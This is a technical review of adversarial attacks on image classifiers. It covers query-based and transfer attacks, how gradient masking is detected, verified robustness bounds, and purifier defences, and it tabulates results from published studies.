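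The best number of steps can also vary between targets. *LGV* (2022) chose 50 steps using validation success rates. With an ordinary surrogate, success peaked at about 50 steps on every target. With the further-trained LGV surrogate, success at 50 steps was still at its best on ResNet-family targets but was already falling on two Inception networks. A validation set should therefore include more than one architecture.

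The evaluator should rule out a difference in perturbation size before attributing an iterated attack's weaker transfer to overfitting. One simple control under an $L_\infty$ budget is to replace the attack's perturbation $\delta$ with $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\delta)$, which moves every altered pixel as far as FGSM would, and retest the images. If the gap to FGSM disappears, the attack had left part of its budget unused. Otherwise, its perturbation directions transfer less well than FGSM's.

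If the test is meant to represent an attacker who gets no feedback from the target, the evaluator has to choose the stopping point before any images reach the target, as with the stages of the cascade.

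## Applying the fixes to query-based attacks

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) did not test any query-based attacks. Their transfer results don't show whether the fixes would help such attacks, because a purely query-based attacker has no surrogate gradient to repair. Which fixes still apply depends on what the attacker computes from the target's outputs.

### From outputs to a search direction

The most direct way to estimate a gradient from scores is to nudge one pixel value up and down and see how much the attack's objective $f$ changes:

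$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes only pixel value $i$. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used $h = 0.0001$. An input image for Inception-v3 has 268,203 pixel values, so estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids this by updating only 128 pixel values at a time.

NES changes every pixel value at once. It draws random directions $u_i$ and weights each one by the score $F$ it leads to:

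$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\, F(x + \sigma u_i)$$

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, drew the directions in opposite pairs to reduce noise, with $n = 50$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, and gave the sign of the estimate to PGD. Their targeted attack on Inception-v3, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries, enough for about 230 gradient estimates. SPSA is similar. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) describes it as measuring finite differences in random directions, combining them into one gradient and taking a PGD step. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran SPSA with a batch size of 8,192 for 40 iterations, or about 328,000 samples per image.

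These estimates are very rough. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derived the error of an estimate built from $q$ random directions in $D$ dimensions. For uniformly random directions, their result implies

$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{q}{D + q - 1}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. Fifty NES samples in opposite pairs give 25 directions, so the cosine is about 0.01 on Inception-v3. The attack works because hundreds of slightly helpful steps add up.

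Square Attack makes a random change to a square patch of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves, without estimating a gradient. In *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) explain that successful $L_\infty$ perturbations consist almost entirely of changes of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, and that Square Attack samples its changes accordingly.

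Label-only attackers get the least information from the target. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that the target already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. HopSkipJump also estimates a direction at the boundary by trying random points nearby and averaging their directions, with a plus sign for those the target misclassifies and a minus sign for the rest. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute score from labels by checking how consistently 50 random neighbours of an image received the chosen class. That attack succeeded on 90% of images but needed a median of 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many as the attack that used scores.

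### Vanishing loss becomes a precision problem

Suppose a target has two classes and a logit margin of 18.73, the mean for the images that survived FGSM in the 2020 tests. If a query lowers the margin by 0.1, the top probability falls by about $8 \times 10^{-10}$. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the target returns exactly 1 both times and the finite difference is zero. A change of 0.1 is also a generous assumption, because with $\sigma = 0.001$, a typical NES sample changes the margin by that much only if the margin's gradient has a length of about 100.

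The other class's probability still carries the information. It rises from $7.3 \times 10^{-9}$ to $8.1 \times 10^{-9}$, and 32-bit numbers of that size are accurate to about seven digits. Taking logarithms recovers the margin:

$$\log p_1 - \log p_2 = z_1 - z_2$$

The softmax denominator cancels, so this works with any number of classes. An attacker who sees all the probabilities can also divide the logits by $T$, because $\log p / T$ and $z / T$ have the same softmax. With $T = 10$, the same 0.1 change moves the top probability by about 0.001, over a million times as much as before.

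ZOO had a version of this fix in 2017. For an image with true class $t$, its untargeted loss is

$$f(x) = \max\Big\{\log p_t - \max_{i \neq t} \log p_i,\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

The attack lowers this loss, and $\kappa$ sets how far past the boundary it continues. The first term equals the logit margin, up to rounding. Chen and colleagues called the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of loss to search for a distribution of adversarial examples. The baseline versions of attacks like these already include the vanishing-loss fix.

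The NES attack estimates the gradient of a single class's raw probability. This causes little trouble in the targeted tests by Ilyas and colleagues, because the target class usually starts with a tiny probability and PGD uses only the sign of the estimate. An untargeted version that tried to lower the true class's probability would stall at a margin of 18.73. It could instead raise the runner-up's probability, which is the other 2020 fix for vanishing loss and needs no logarithm.

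Both remedies depend on what the target returns. If it rounds probabilities to four decimal places, the runner-up's probability in the two-class example becomes zero once the margin passes 9.9. With two decimal places the limit is 5.3, which is below the mean margin of 7.20 for even the images that FGSM fooled in 2020. Some services return less information than that. Google Cloud Vision gave Ilyas and colleagues confidence scores for only some of its labels, and the scores didn't add up to one. For such cases they designed an attack that starts from a picture of the chosen class and gradually blends in the original. With only the top label and its score, the attack took a median of 49,624 queries on Inception-v3.

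Very large margins are worse because the runner-up's probability underflows to zero at a margin of about 103. Taking the logarithm then can't recover the margin, and a query-based attacker can't rescale the logits before the softmax. The fixes that exposed neural level sets, which had margins in the thousands, would therefore be unavailable to a score-based attacker unless the target returned logits. Evaluators testing their own model can give the attack the logits.

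Random search attacks such as Square Attack can stall in the same way, because a loss that is zero before and after a change doesn't show whether the change helped. Square Attack is probably less prone to this than finite differences, because its changes are much larger.

Label-only attacks avoid the problem because they use only the predicted class, which doesn't depend on the size of the margin, and because they work near the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero. But they need many queries, so recovering the margin from the scores is worth trying first.

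### Smoothing without a backward pass

The smoothing fix has no backward pass to change here, but the finite steps of a query-based attack do some smoothing anyway. NES follows the gradient of the average score over a Gaussian cloud of points around the image. Consider a ReLU unit with input $u$, and suppose the cloud makes that input vary with standard deviation $s$. The slope of the unit's average output is

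$$\frac{d}{du}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, u + s\xi)\big] = \Phi\Big(\frac{u}{s}\Big)$$

where $\xi$ is standard normal noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope is simply the probability that the unit is on. For a unit at $-0.1$ with $s = 0.1$, it is 0.16, compared with 0 for ReLU and 0.45 for the softplus curve used in 2020.

At the usual settings the effect is much weaker. With $\sigma = 0.001$, a unit's input varies by 0.1 only if its gradient with respect to the image has a length of 100. If the length is 10, then $s = 0.01$ and the slope at $-0.1$ is practically zero, so the blur affects only units that are about to switch. An attacker can widen the blur by raising $\sigma$, which requires no extra queries and is the nearest equivalent of the smoothing fix. But it is cruder, because it blurs the whole network and not just the kinks.

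Smoothing is even less useful for Square Attack and the label-only attacks. They test each candidate by running the real network on it, so each unit is on or off as it would be in the finished attack.

There is a little evidence on whether finite steps find anything that exact gradients miss. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) suggests that SPSA may sometimes reach better solutions than attacks that use only analytic gradients, but it found that the perturbations from SPSA and PGD were similarly strong for almost all images on adversarially trained networks. The 2020 fixes also gained very little on these networks, so a comparison on ordinarily trained networks would be more informative.

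### The price of a curvature-based start

Starting PGD along the approximate top eigenvector of the Hessian requires two extra gradients. Estimating them with full finite differences takes 12,288 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and over a million for an Inception-v3 input.

A start estimated with NES takes few queries but is hardly better than a random start, which takes none. The start is computed from the difference between two gradients. At 50 queries per gradient, this takes 100 queries, less than 1% of the number used in the median attack. If both estimates use the same 25 directions, the cosine between the estimated difference and the true one is about 0.01 on Inception-v3 and 0.09 on CIFAR-10, so the estimated start is nearly perpendicular to the intended one. If they use different directions, the noise in the two estimates doesn't cancel and the result is worse.

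For a cosine of 0.5, the attacker would need about $D/3$ directions and four queries for each. That is about 4,100 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with the 5,000 that AutoAttack allows Square Attack for its whole search, and about 358,000 on Inception-v3.

The fix for vanishing loss replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin. This removes the curvature that the softmax adds to cross-entropy, which is much of the curvature this start is designed to find.

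ZOO can get one kind of curvature almost for free. The two queries that estimate a pixel's gradient also give its second derivative, with one more query at $x$ that all the pixels share:

$$\hat h_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - 2 f(x) + f(x - h e_i)}{h^2}$$

This measures curvature only along single pixel values, so it can't find the top eigenvector. Chen and colleagues used it for Newton's method, which divides each gradient by the matching curvature. In their 2017 experiments, Adam, a standard optimiser that uses only gradients, was faster, perhaps partly because of rounding. With $h = 0.0001$, an error of one millionth in $f$ becomes an error of about 0.005 in the gradient but 100 in the curvature.

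Running more steps, the simpler remedy for slow attacks, carries over directly, but each step uses queries. With a budget of 5,000 queries, an attacker can run 100 NES steps with 50 queries each, or 50 steps with 100 queries each and a somewhat better gradient estimate.

### Guiding the queries with a surrogate

Hybrid attacks bring back a gradient that the fixes can act on. The P-RGF method of Cheng and colleagues computes a surrogate's gradient, scales it to length 1 and calls it $v$. It then queries the target in random directions that lean towards $v$:

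$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\; v + \sqrt{1 - \lambda}\; \xi_i$$

Each $\xi_i$ is a random direction perpendicular to $v$, and $\lambda$ controls how much the attack relies on the surrogate. The best $\lambda$ depends on $\alpha$, the cosine between $v$ and the target's gradient. The attacker can estimate $\alpha$ from one finite difference along $v$ and a few in random directions, which give the length of the target's gradient.

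The better the surrogate, the larger $\lambda$ should be. The method uses $v$ alone, and saves the $q$ queries it would have spent, once

$$\alpha^2 \ge \frac{2q - 1}{D + 2q - 2}$$

With $q = 50$, this happens at a cosine of about 0.02 for Inception-v3 and 0.18 for CIFAR-10, so even a poor surrogate gradient is often a better guide than 50 random queries.

A fix to the surrogate's loss or backward pass changes $v$, and it helps if it raises $\alpha$. A hybrid attacker can check this on each image, unlike an attacker who relies on transfer alone. A small step of length $\sigma$ along $v$ changes the target's objective by about $\sigma \alpha \|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the target's gradient. The length of $g$ is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can compute $v$ with and without the fix, use one query to test each, and keep the one that raises the objective more. The attacker still needs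 an objective whose gradient on the target isn't zero. Cheng and colleagues assume this, but cross-entropy on a very confident target can break the assumption in practice.

Yang and colleagues came close to testing one of the fixes in a hybrid. They kept the surrogate's logits $\hat z$ but took the probabilities $p$ from the target:

$$\ell = (p_t - 1)\,\hat z_t + \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\, \hat z_i$$

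When the attacker differentiates this, the surrogate supplies the gradient of each logit and the target determines its weight. These weights can still round to zero if the target is very confident. A second version avoids that by maximising $\hat z_r - \hat z_t$, where $r$ is the target's runner-up. This is nearly the same as the runner-up fix, but it removes the risk that the surrogate ranks the classes differently from the target.

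In 2022 experiments on ImageNet, the two losses cut the average number of queries in existing hybrid attacks, including P-RGF, by factors of 1.2 to 2.9. The savings probably come more from matching the target's class weights than from repairing small gradients, since the experiments didn't select for images with large margins.

Yang and colleagues also compared attacks with a limit of five queries, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, VGG-16 as the target and $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Their own attack succeeded on 55.9% of images, P-RGF on 34.9%, and Square Attack, which had no surrogate, on 38.2%. Plain MI-FGSM succeeded on 47.0% without any queries. A hybrid such as P-RGF can therefore do worse than simple transfer when it has very few queries, although the settings also differed, with MI-FGSM taking ten small steps and P-RGF using much larger ones.

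A better surrogate direction can matter more than a larger query budget. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues gave P-RGF directions from two targeted transfer attacks. One was a version of MI-FGSM, and the other pushed the image's features at five layers of the surrogate towards those of the chosen class. The table shows targeted success rates (%) for attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

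| Queries | MI-FGSM direction | Feature-based direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 57.9 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 70.5 |
| 500 | 7.5 | 81.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 87.3 |
| 2,000 | 14.9 | 92.9 |

The weaker direction did far worse with 2,000 queries than the stronger one did with none. The first ten of the 15 iterations used only the surrogate, so the test can't show whether the stronger direction guided the queries better or gave them a better starting point. The feature-based attack also isn't one of the 2020 fixes, but the result suggests that a fix that improves transfer could remain useful after queries are added.

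### Testing for masked gradients

Query-based attacks can also be used to check white-box ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that an attack without gradients should almost always do worse than one with them, so if it does better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. In the 2019 test with 8,192 samples, SPSA did worse than PGD, as expected. The model kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD.

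The check works only if the two attacks don't fail for the same reason. If PGD uses a cross-entropy loss that vanishes, and the query-based attack uses the same loss computed from rounded probabilities, both will fail and the model will look robust. To avoid this, the query-based attack should use the logit margin instead.

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, with a very low learning rate. The resulting model masked its gradients even though every part of it was differentiable and the front end had a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow. They also built randomised ensembles, which pick one of three networks at random for every prediction or gradient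 computation.

The table gives their 2024 accuracies (%) for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The last column shows accuracy under PGD with the front end left out of the gradient computation, which works because the front end barely changes the image. With 500 test images, the margins of error are up to six points.

| Target | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | PGD bypassing the front end |
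|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| One network with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Random choice of three | 92 | 2 | 76 | 66 | – |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 64 | 3 |

The single network with a front end appears strongly robust when tested with PGD, but it has almost no robustness to either query-based attack. As a control, Boytsov and colleagues ran finite-difference PGD on a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training and no front end. Accuracy was 53% under this attack and 42% under standard PGD, so standard PGD was the stronger attack, as is normal.

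Randomisation defeats the same query-based attacks even without a front end. Suppose two of the networks have margins of 8 and 5 on an image, and a small step changes each margin by 0.01. If the first query reaches one network and the second reaches the other, the attacker sees a change of about 3, almost all of it from the switch between networks. Averaging over repeated queries reduces this noise slowly, because halving it takes four times as many queries. Standard PGD doesn't have this problem, because it computes each gradient on a single network. Boytsov and colleagues found that PGD produced examples that worked on all three networks when the networks shared an architecture. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* had already named randomised models as the most common case in which gradient-free attacks fail.

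When the two defences are combined, neither kind of attack reveals the weakness. AutoAttack's version for randomised models doesn't help much, because it contains only gradient attacks. In another 2024 test, Boytsov and colleagues added front ends to classifiers adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. The randomised ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under gradient attacks and Square Attack together, but 18.2% against adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their front ends.

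A query-based attack that reveals masking may still underestimate how weak the model is. One network from the same test kept 92.4% accuracy under the gradient attacks, 41.0% when Square Attack was added, and 15.2% with examples made without the front end. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with a front end kept 21% accuracy under Square Attack and 62% under finite-difference PGD, but 0% when PGD bypassed the front end.

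An evaluator who controls the model can switch off the random choice and query each network separately. This would reveal the masking in the CIFAR-10 ensemble, because Square Attack cut the accuracy of the single ResNet-18 with a front end to 1%.

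## What a transfer result shows about robustness

A transferred example that fools the target proves that the target isn't robust on that input, regardless of which surrogate produced the example or how many attempts the attacker needed. Anyone can check this by measuring the change against the perturbation budget and running the target once. The proof requires that the image still show its original class and that the target always give the same answer for the same image. A model that adds random noise to its input may get an image wrong once and right the next time.

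A failed transfer proves only that one perturbation didn't work. In their July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 4/255 on two ResNet-50 networks, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. White-box PGD fooled the ordinary network on every image and the adversarially trained one on 32.2%. When they tested each network on the other's adversarial examples, 5.6% fooled the ordinary network and 0.4% fooled the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network thus resisted more than 94% of the transferred attacks despite having essentially no robustness at this budget.

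### The same targets under both kinds of attack

Lee and Chandrakasan tested their WRN-28 networks against white-box and transfer attacks in 2020, both with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and nine gradient computations per attempt. The table shows accuracy (%) under compensated PGD. The transfer columns give the target's accuracy with the least and most effective of the six surrogates.

| Target's training | No attack | Transfer, least effective surrogate | Transfer, most effective surrogate | White-box |
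|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.67 | 81.16 | 78.47 | 64.82 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.75 | 81.55 | 70.76 | 12.79 |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34 | 79.29 | 48.71 | 2.25 |
| Weight decay | 93.64 | 85.55 | 7.72 | 0.02 |

An evaluator with only the transfer results could easily rank these networks wrongly. When the surrogate had excessive weight decay, the network with the input-gradient penalty scored 81.55%, the adversarially trained one 81.08% and the spectrally normalised one 79.29%. The adversarially trained network leads by 52 points under white-box PGD, but here it comes second and all three are within 2.3 points of each other.

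Attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate produce a stranger ranking, in which the weight-decay network does best despite having almost no white-box accuracy. Its accuracy under these attacks was 85.55%, compared with 79.53% for the input-gradient network and 75.04% for the spectrally normalised one. It also lost the fewest points relative to its accuracy without an attack.

The shared-vulnerability study divides the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. In the 2020 results, the input-gradient network lost 18.99 points to transfer from the most effective surrogate and 76.96 points to the white-box attack, a ratio of 25%. The adversarially trained network lost 4.20 and 17.85 points, a ratio of 24%. The ratios are nearly equal even though the adversarially trained network is far more robust, so the ratio mostly reflects how well the surrogate matches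 the target.

Transferred images can still tighten a white-box bound, because a robust input has to withstand both attacks. If white-box PGD had missed every image behind the adversarially trained network's 4.20-point loss, counting both attacks would lower the upper bound from 64.82% to 60.62%. If PGD had already fooled the network on all of those images, the bound wouldn't change. The 2020 paper gives only totals, so the overlap is unknown. An evaluator who saves the result for each image can compute the combined figure without rerunning either attack.

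### A check on the white-box attack

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including ignoring the target's gradient and training a surrogate. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as any transfer attack with the same budget. If a transfer attack does better than the white-box attack the evaluator ran, the white-box attack missed some adversarial examples within that budget.

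The first-order account of transfer leads to the same expectation. When a surrogate's gradient gives a stronger attack than the target's own, either the target's computed gradient is inaccurate or the loss curves so much within the perturbation budget that the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts which perturbations raise the loss.

Lee and Chandrakasan found a case like this in 2020 on their small CIFAR-10 network without regularisation. White-box FGSM with a budget of 8/255 left the network with 14.04% accuracy, and FGSM examples from a surrogate left it with 13.22%. The surrogate had the same architecture, width and starting weights, but they trained it with weight decay. Weight decay probably made the surrogate's margins smaller, so its gradients were still useful for an attack where the target's had become inaccurate.

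They also plotted the loss around an image on which the white-box attack failed but the transferred attack succeeded. The target's cross-entropy loss on this image was zero. Moving along the target's own gradient didn't raise the loss, even at 16/255, but moving along the surrogate's gradient or the gradient from the runner-up fix raised it easily.

The 0.82-point difference is 82 images out of 10,000. If the two attacks missed largely unrelated sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be about half a point, so the transferred attack's lead could be chance. Even a tie would be suspicious, though, because transfer attacks normally do much worse than white-box ones. Aiming at the runner-up lowered accuracy under white-box FGSM to 3.08% and put the white-box attack ahead by ten points, as expected. These results are better evidence than the original difference that the white-box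 attack had been failing and was repaired.

Athalye and colleagues recommended this comparison in 2018 as one of several tests for masked gradients. They also recommended checking that a many-step attack does better than a one-step attack. The small network passes that test easily because PGD fools it on nearly every image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the same logic as the transfer check in its test comparing white-box attacks with gradient-free ones.

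### Masking that passes the check

Comparing transfer accuracy with white-box accuracy is a weak check for overstated robustness when the surrogate is poor. In the 2020 tests, baseline PGD left the spectrally normalised WRN-28 with 7.50% accuracy in the white-box test, while the best baseline transfer attack left it with 52.61%, so the network passed the check by 45 points. The fixes then lowered the white-box figure to 2.25%, so baseline PGD had overstated the network's robust accuracy by a factor of at least three. A transfer attack would have had to reduce accuracy below 7.50% to reveal the problem, and none of the six surrogates produced one that came close.

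Masking can also be severe without showing up in a direct transfer test. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined label smoothing, which trains a model towards less confident answers, with one-step adversarial training and a large random change to each training image. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.75, the training label gives the true class a probability of 0.25 and each wrong class about 0.083. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, increasing the smoothing factor raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 0% to about 75%. Most of this effect disappeared when they trained with ten-step attacks instead.

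Images transferred directly from a surrogate were a weak attack on the masked model. Naseer and colleagues therefore kept white-box access to the target and used the surrogate as a guide. Let $f$ and $h$ be the logits of the target and the surrogate, $x$ the clean image and $x'$ the altered one. Part of their loss is

$$\ell_{cd} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x'),\,h(x'))}}{e^{\cos(f(x),\,f(x'))} + e^{\cos(f(x'),\,h(x'))}}$$

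The attack lowers $\ell_{cd}$, which moves the target's logits away from their values on the clean image and towards the surrogate's logits on the altered image. At the same time, it raises a cross-entropy term. This term divides the target's logits by their length, which removes the effect of very large or very small logits, and multiplies each by the surrogate's logit for the same class.

The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. These 2022 results show how badly ordinary PGD had failed. Feature scattering and adversarial mixup are published defences that use label smoothing, and the two standard forms of adversarial training also used it in this test.

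| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 42.0 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial mixup | 43.2 | 1.9 |
| PGD adversarial training | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| TRADES | 28.3 | 25.4 |

Under PGD, the two published defences look much more robust than standard adversarial training. Under the guided attack they have almost no accuracy left.

Naseer and colleagues say that these defences generally pass the 2018 tests, but judging by their own figures, a query-based test would probably have caught one of them, feature scattering, on two of three datasets. In 2022, Square Attack left feature scattering with 24.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while a 100-step gradient attack on cross-entropy left it with 44.8%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack left 59.1% and the gradient attack left 64.2%. The gradient attack was stronger only on SVHN, where it left 24.5% and Square Attack left 65.7%.

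Much of the failure also comes from the loss function. On CIFAR-100, replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 3.0% without a surrogate model. An evaluator should therefore try a different loss even if the model passes the transfer check.

### What verification can prove

An attack can only lower the upper bound on robustness. Raising the lower bound above zero requires a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer. For a ReLU network, mixed-integer programming can provide this proof by representing the network with linear constraints and binary variables, then checking whether any perturbation satisfies the constraints and causes a misclassification.

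Suppose that, over all permitted perturbations, a unit's input $u$ stays between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $m$. The standard description of its output $a$ uses a variable $b$ that is 0 or 1:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge u, \qquad a \le m\,b, \qquad a \le u - l(1-b)$$

If $b = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $a = u$, so the unit is on. If $b = 0$, the first and third force $a = 0$, and the second then requires $u \le 0$, so the unit is off. The constraints describe ReLU exactly, unlike a gradient, which describes it only at one point.

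Any solution the solver finds is an adversarial example, and if it proves that none exists, the image is robust. The number of on-off patterns makes this difficult. A unit that stays on or stays off for every permitted perturbation needs no variable, but 100 units that can be either on or off have $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$. Solvers rule out most of these without checking each one, but the method still becomes impractical for large networks.

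In 2020, Lee and Chandrakasan compared PGD with verified bounds on networks that other researchers had trained to be provably robust. They gave both versions of PGD five attempts per image. The table shows percentages of inputs, with $L_\infty$ budgets.

| Network and budget | Verified lower bound | Baseline PGD | Compensated PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.81 | 78.96 | 77.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.80 | 51.76 | 51.18 |
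| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.40 | 23.49 | 22.86 |

The fixes closed 51%, 30% and 58% of the gap between baseline PGD and the verified bound. Smoothing accounted for most of the improvement on the MNIST networks, and the vanishing-loss fix accounted for most of it on the CIFAR-10 networks. On the last network, only 0.46% of inputs remain undecided, meaning that the attack failed on them but nobody has proved them robust. Some may have adversarial examples that PGD missed, and others may be robust even though the verifier couldn't prove it.

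On the MNIST network whose exact robustness is known, compensated PGD still overestimated robustness by 1.69 points, so even with all three fixes it can miss adversarial examples on a small network.

Transfer tests leave a much wider range of possible robust accuracy than white-box tests. The best transfer attack on the input-gradient WRN-28 shows only that, without a proof, its robust accuracy could be from 0% to 70.76%. White-box PGD narrows the range to between 0% and 12.79%. Transfer attacks from more surrogates could lower the 70.76% limit, but no number of failed transfers would raise the lower limit above 0%.

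### Resistance to transfer as a goal

A company that runs a private model may care more about the attackers it faces than about the worst possible perturbation. Fenaux and colleagues argue that it can prevent white-box attacks by keeping the parameters secret and hinder query-based attacks by limiting queries. Neither measure stops transfer attacks, so they consider these the most realistic and threatening of the three. PubDef, a 2024 defence, follows similar reasoning and trains a model specifically to resist transfer attacks from publicly available models.

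Accuracy under transfer estimates how well the target withstands attackers with certain surrogates, which is useful to know but different from robustness. If those attackers obtain better surrogates, the figure can fall even though the target hasn't changed. Fenaux and colleagues found that testing with only undefended surrogates can understate an attack's damage by a factor of up to 3.73. They also found that attackers do better if they know whether the target has a defence, so a provider may gain some protection by keeping that secret, though this doesn't help if the model's weights are public.

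White-box robustness protects against transfer more durably, because an input with no adversarial examples within the budget is safe from every surrogate. Djilani and colleagues found in 2024 that models that do well against AutoAttack also tend to resist black-box attacks, and they suggest using white-box robustness as a proxy for black-box robustness. The table shows attack success rates (%) from their ImageNet tests with a budget of 4/255. All five target models were adversarially trained, and the ten transfer attacks used ordinary surrogates.

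| Target | AutoAttack | Best of ten transfer attacks | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 2.27 | 20.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 2.92 | 16.05 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 42.87 | 2.78 | 15.09 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 0.91 | 8.71 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 1.14 | 8.65 |

The two transformers are harder to fool than the three ResNets in every column. They also had extensive data augmentation and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show which part of their training helped.

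Of the three ResNets, which had the same kind of training, AutoAttack fooled ResNet-18 most often, but each of the ten transfer attacks fooled it least often. This suggests that white-box robustness can't be used to rank models this similar by their resistance to transfer. The result isn't strong evidence that ResNet-18 resists transfer better, because the differences are mostly below one point and the attacks' results are probably correlated. The three models ranked in the same order under Square Attack as under AutoAttack.

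Much of the resistance to transfer attacks also has little to do with robustness. AutoAttack found adversarial examples on 43.84% of images for ResNet-50, while the best transfer attack found them on 2.92%. On most of the images where only AutoAttack succeeded, the model withstood the transfer attack only because the attacker had the wrong surrogate. The ensemble that ranked second under AutoAttack, however, did poorly against transfer attacks. AutoAttack may have overestimated its robustness, or transfer attacks may have found a larger share of its adversarial examples than they did for other models.

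### Defences that transfer attacks broke

Some defences have looked strong in white-box tests and then failed against transferred images. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then restores the image with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) before classification. White-box attacks on such a defence are difficult because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and because the noise changes on every run.

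Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, tested 23 transfer attacks on nine defences, using ImageNet pictures with perturbations of up to 16/255. DiffPure misclassified 8.3% of the pictures without an attack and 13.1% under transferred PGD. CDA, which trains a network to generate perturbations, raised the figure to 62.0%, and RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, raised it to 69.4%. No other attack raised it above 37.4%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that DiffPure gives a false sense of security.

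A network with $L_\infty$ adversarial training misclassified 22.2% of the pictures without an attack. Under 22 of the same 23 attacks, its error rate stayed between 21.7% and 26.0%, but RFA raised it to 62.0%. An evaluator who had not run RFA would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness at this budget.

The choice of attack matters as much for purifiers, defences that clean up an image before a model classifies it. NRP, a purifier that uses a trained network, had an error rate of 78.9% under transferred PGD in 2022 but only 3.9% under CDA, which is lower than its 9.8% on unaltered images. Zhao and colleagues think NRP has overfitted to smooth perturbations like CDA's, which resemble those it was trained on.

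Although the budget was large, the size of the changes to the pictures explains little of CDA and RFA's greater success against DiffPure. Based on the signal-to-noise ratios in the 2022 paper, the average squared change within the same limit was about 2.5 times PGD's for CDA and 2.3 times for RFA. But it was also 2.1 times PGD's for MI-FGSM, which raised DiffPure's error rate to only 21.4%. This measure doesn't capture what the changes look like, which may still matter.

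### From one purifier to another

The July 2026 study by Wang and colleagues provides newer evidence at a smaller budget. They made adversarial examples on one surrogate, a light diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, and tried them on eight other purifiers: a mean filter, a Gaussian filter with added noise, JPEG compression and five diffusion-based purifiers, including DiffPure. Their attack, PGDTransfer, is ordinary PGD with the gradient taken through both the purifier and the classifier and averaged over five random runs.

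With a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight purifiers and the classifier with no purifier, and 79.5% across the purifiers alone. Its success rate ranged from 58.0% on a diffusion purifier to 96.2% on the Gaussian filter. PGD examples made without any purifier succeeded only 16.5% of the time on average against the same eight purifiers. On DiffPure, success rose from 6.0% with those PGD examples to 63.6% with the attack.

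Some of these successes may not be due to the attack. Wang and colleagues say they used only images that every system classified correctly, but they also report that the purifiers were only 87.0% to 97.8% accurate on unaltered images. If those accuracies are for the same images, about seven of the 79.5 points could be errors the purifiers make even without an attack, though the remaining effect would still be very large.

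A bigger limitation is that the surrogate and all the targets shared one ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker had its exact parameters and lacked only the target's purifier. Wang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the purifiers, and they point out that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer. Examples made with a mean filter fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. The researchers suggest that a weak purifier lets the attack use details that a stronger one smooths away, while a perturbation that survives a strong purifier also survives weaker ones.

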